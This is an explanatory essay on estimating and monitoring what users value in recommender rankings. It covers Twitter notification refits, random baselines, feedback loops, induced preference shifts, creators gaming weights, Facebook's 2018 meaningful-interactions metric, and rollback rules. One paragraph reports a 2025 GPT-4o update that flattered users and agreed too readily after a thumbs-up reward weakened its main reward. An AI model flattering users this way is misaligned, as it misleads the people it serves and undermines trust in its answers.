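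Refitting can correct an estimate, because fresh logs reflect how people use the product now. It can also build on an earlier mistake.

### Refitting the Twitter model

In the invented example from earlier sections, users clicked on 100,000 of a million notifications, pressed "See less often" on 400 of those they clicked, and clicked on 4% of random notifications. Suppose the model's values were correct at that point, and consider two possible launches.

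In one, the new ranking replaces half of the unwanted notifications with wanted ones. In the other, it picks notifications with teasing headlines, which draw 50,000 extra clicks from people who don't value what they find. The team then refits the model exactly as before, with half of all notifications assumed to be valued. The true values are in brackets:

| | Before launch | Fewer unwanted notifications | More teasing headlines |
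|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100,000 | 130,000 | 150,000 |
| Presses after a click | 400 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Value of a click | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.85 (0.92) | 0.87 (0.53) |
| Value of a like | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.99 (0.95) |
| Value of a reply | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.90) |
| Average for all notifications | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.50) |

The team fixes the average "not valued" probability at 0.50, so comparing the average before and after launch cannot show whether notifications improved. In the good launch, the share of unwanted notifications fell from 50% to 25%, but the refit still assumes 50%, so it doubles every "not valued" probability.

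If the team instead applied the old values to the new logs, the average would rise only to 0.51, because those values are based on how likely an ignored notification was to be unwanted before.

The bad launch is more worrying because the refitted values of clicks, likes and replies all go up, even though users complain three and a half times as often after clicking. The refit still counts only 20,000 clicks as unvalued, so 1,400 presses imply that annoyed users press the button 7% of the time instead of 2%. Each press then represents only about 14 unvalued notifications, down from 50, so the presses on likes and replies reduce their values by less. If opt-outs and the presses on them stayed the same, the value of turning notifications off would rise from −0.20 to 0.66.

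The refit also affects the next ranking by widening the gap in value between a clicked notification and an ignored one from 0.33 to 0.43. The wider gap gives clicks more weight, which favors teasing headlines because they are good at attracting clicks.

In the good launch, the estimate gets noisier as the notifications improve, because presses on replies fall from four to two.

### Why the random sample should continue

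A platform can detect both problems if it keeps sending a small share of notifications at random. The Twitter model assumes that nobody values these, so the press rate among clicked random notifications directly measures how readily annoyed users press the button. In the example, this rate is 2% both before and after either launch. The refit implies 1% after the good launch and 7% after the bad one, neither of which matches the measured 2%.

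The team could then use the 2% instead of the rate from the refit. After the good launch, 200 presses would represent 10,000 unvalued clicks, which gives the correct value of 0.92 per click. After the bad launch, 1,400 presses would represent 70,000 unvalued clicks, which gives the correct value of 0.53.

If the press rate in the random sample itself fell to 1%, it would most likely be because people had given up on the button. Without the sample, the team couldn't tell this apart from a real improvement, since both would halve the number of presses.

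The random sample also has to be recent. Suppose a redesign makes people click 50% more on everything, so that the click rate rises from 4% to 6% for random notifications and from 10% to 15% overall. The estimated value of a click stays at 0.80 if it is calculated with a fresh random sample, but rises to 0.87 if it is calculated with the old 4%, even though users value the notifications no more than before.

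Milli and colleagues note that platforms often already have random data because they test new algorithms against a random baseline. Continuing the sample still means sending users mostly unwanted notifications. At the example's rates, it takes 125,000 random notifications to get 100 presses. The measured press rate may also be too low for misleading headlines, which might annoy people more than a dull random notification does. If users do value some random notifications, the measured rate will be off, but probably by a similar amount each month, so the trend would still be informative.

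### Logs shaped by earlier recommendations

Even if users and creators don't change, a ranking affects the data used to train later rankings. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied this in a simulation of 100 users whose tastes never changed.

Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, social connections and patterns in past choices against a random recommender and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item. Users knew almost all of what an item was worth to them, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. To be chosen over the top item, an item in tenth place had to appeal to a user more than six times as much.

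They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured overlap as the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. When they trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step on all the data so far, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing. Users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices, and those who benefited least generally overlapped most with their partner.

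This is evidence that retraining alone can narrow what people choose, but it doesn't establish how much this happens on a real platform. The strong pull of the top positions affects the results, although Chaney and colleagues say they held for other versions of that pull.

If the first value estimate is too low for posts by small accounts, the system sends fewer notifications about them and collects less of the evidence that would correct the estimate. This problem might be worse for notifications than for a list, because users can't scroll down to a notification that Twitter never sent.

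Chaney and colleagues also warn that offline tests on such logs favour systems similar to the one that produced the logs. In a comparison of the two rankings, Twitter's logs would favour the old one before launch and the new one a year later, even if the new one were no better. They advise recording what the recommender did as well as what users did. In a preliminary trial, they found that reweighting the data could make the simulated users better off and their choices less alike.

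### Users whose preferences change

A ranking might also change what people want. If someone who liked local news sees celebrity gossip for six months and comes to enjoy it, they will give it more likes and better survey answers. A value model would record an improvement, which would be accurate by their current preferences.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating before launch how a recommender will change users' preferences. They train a model on past logs to infer each user's preferences from what the user saw and chose. They then simulate the same users step by step under a new recommender to predict how their preferences would change.

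Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points: the preferences a user started with and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. For each, they calculate how engaging someone with those preferences would have found the items that users chose under the new recommender. A low score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove harm, since people's tastes can change for good reasons.

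They tested this on simulated users, with these results (higher is better):

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with both reference scores added to its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

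The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. Those users were happy with the recommendations, but would have got nothing from them under their original preferences. Adding the reference scores to the recommender's goal largely fixed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it.

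Those figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which can't be observed on a real platform. With preferences estimated from logs, the method still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised recommender's score on the last measure was 2.05 instead of −1.09. The method might therefore help a team choose between two rankings without revealing that one of them is harmful.

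Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed their simulation so that manipulation benefits the recommender, and they say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The Twitter estimate scores reactions to one notification at a time, so a system that ranked by it would be most like the simulated recommender that maximises immediate engagement. That recommender also shifted preferences, though less.

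A platform could check whether the new ranking changes real users' tastes by showing people in a holdout some of the notifications that the ranking sends to similar users. If the users who get the new ranking like these notifications much more than the holdout does, the ranking may have changed their tastes. They might also just have learned to appreciate something good, so the platform would need to ask them about it.

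### Creators who learn the weights

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses a mathematical model to analyse how creators respond to a ranking formula. Two creators compete to be ranked first for one user, and the platform ranks their posts by a weighted sum of predicted user behaviours, as X does. Each creator can put effort into increasing a behaviour without improving the post, for example by writing a clickbait title to get clicks.

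At equilibrium, when neither creator can gain by changing strategy, both put in the same effort:

effort on a behaviour = c × weight / cost of manipulating it

The factor c is the same for every behaviour. It is largest when a small gain in score is most likely to change who ranks first. If two behaviours are equally easy to manipulate but one has 30 times the weight of the other, creators put 30 times as much effort into that one.

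Since both creators put in equal effort, it cancels out and the better post is as likely to come first as if neither had tried. The user loses nothing, while both creators waste their effort. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to manipulate. They depend on how well it separates good posts from bad ones and on how precisely the platform can predict it:

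best weight ∝ separation / variance of the prediction

Suppose likes separate good posts from bad by 0.3 and replies by 0.2, but predictions of likes have three times the variance. Replies should then get twice the weight of likes, even though a like is better evidence of value.

The result that users lose nothing depends on the assumption that creators can't change the quality of their posts. If a formula rewards anger and a newspaper responds by writing worse articles, users lose. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that the result would also fail if effort made posts better.

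The study tested its formula on counts of reactions to links shared on Facebook in 2017. It treated a "love" reaction as a sure sign of value and gave other reactions credit according to their correlation with it. The weights for ranking each month's links came from the previous month's data. These weights produced more total value than Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored prediction noise. That result is partly circular, since value was itself a sum of reactions. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, which is more impressive because the judgments of fact-checkers and other experts didn't depend on the formula. But the test replayed old data, so publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights.

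A learned objective has an advantage over fixed weights here. Suppose creators start asking readers to reply, and 2,000 people who clicked on a notification but didn't value it now reply, doubling the replies in the earlier example to 4,000. If these people press "See less often" at the usual 2% rate, presses from people who replied will rise from four to 44, and a refit that counts them properly will cut the value of a reply from 0.90 to 0.45. The ranking will soon stop rewarding these requests, although sincere replies will lose value too. If people who reply out of politeness never press the button, the refit will reward the requests instead.

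Measuring creators' responses directly is difficult because tests on creators can interfere with tests on users. Milli, Pierson and Garg warn that changing the weights periodically isn't always the best response. They suggest watching measures likely to reflect creators' incentives, such as misinformation and the quality of the sites a ranking favours.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

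Facebook's 2018 News Feed change is the best-known live case of creators adapting to an objective meant to capture something better than engagement. It shows how creators may respond to such an objective after launch, but it doesn't test a learned value model, because people at Facebook chose the weights.

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook would encourage interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which he said research had linked to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and original posts, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. A report carried by KEYT, an American television station, dates the plan for the new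 metric to December 2017.

The metric gave one point for a like. It gave five for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely people were connected.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the Washington Post that emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected to the emphasis on anger, because "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight. The equal weighting was also the design problem, since the formula credited a strong reaction whether or not it was a good one.

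BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share had text, the post earned as many points as 545,000 likes, before the multipliers. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

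Facebook's tests in August 2018 looked good for the business. Time spent fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Content from close connections was also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, according to one memo. But in repeated surveys that summer, within months of launch, many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had got worse.

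Evidence about creators came later. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

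This evidence comes from a live platform but isn't experimental. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, which gave it a reason to complain, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, before the new metric. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, the one the weights would create.

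In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped favouring civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content. By September 2020, emoji reactions were worth zero to two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list internal documents that include a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout and a plan to stop counting engagement bait and bullying as meaningful interactions.

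Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. He added that, according to research, certain partisan divisions in "our society" had been growing for many decades, since long before Facebook existed. His point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the narrower charge that the new metric rewarded publishers for divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and said that a team was working to limit this.

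A similar failure happened much faster in a chat product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. Unlike a ranked platform, a chat product has no outside creators to adapt, but in both cases explicit user feedback went into the objective and the resulting model passed the standard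 tests.

### What to monitor and when to roll back

At Facebook, early signs of a problem appeared in surveys but not in the activity figures. A platform that ranks by estimated value should therefore ask a fixed panel of users the same question every month. Changes are easier to detect when the same people answer each time. If 10,000 people answer, about half say yes, and the correlation between their answers in the two months compared is 0.5, the margin of error on the change is about 1 percentage point. With a new sample each month, it would be about 1.4 points. As in a launch test, the panel has to keep members who turn off notifications.

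People in a fixed panel use the new ranking, so their tastes may change along with everyone else's. The platform should therefore also survey people who have just joined, whose tastes the ranking has had little time to change. It can ask both groups about random notifications as well as ranked ones. If new users' ratings of the random ones fall too, creators are probably producing worse posts, because the ranking didn't choose those notifications.

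Each refit needs its own check before it goes live. The platform can save a million notifications from before launch, with the behaviours and survey answers attached, and score them with every new version of the model. The notifications never change, so any difference in scores comes from the model. In the example with teasing headlines, opt-outs in the saved data would score well, and the refit would predict the saved survey answers worse than the previous version did. An engineer could block the refit the same day. The saved set will become outdated as the product changes, so the platform should add a new one every year or so and use both for a while.

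The platform should also decide before launch what would make it go back to the old ranking. Reasonable limits might be a 10% rise in opt-outs compared with the holdout, a fall of two percentage points in the panel's answers, or a refit that puts replies above retweets. The first two need an allowance for chance, because checking one outcome every week raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing several outcomes does. For 12 weekly checks, dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 12 keeps the total risk at about 5%, but misses some smaller problems.

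Rolling back is easy if engineers already keep the old ranking running for a holdout. When they next refit the model, they should leave out the logs from the faulty period. A rollback won't immediately undo users' new habits or what creators have learned to make, which is a reason to set the limits tightly in the first months.

Someone also has to be willing to act on the limits. In April 2020, Facebook's integrity team proposed extending the change for civic and health posts to other content. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook was by then judging corrections to the metric by their effect on that same metric. A rollback limit should therefore be based on survey answers or opt-outs, never on the objective's own score.
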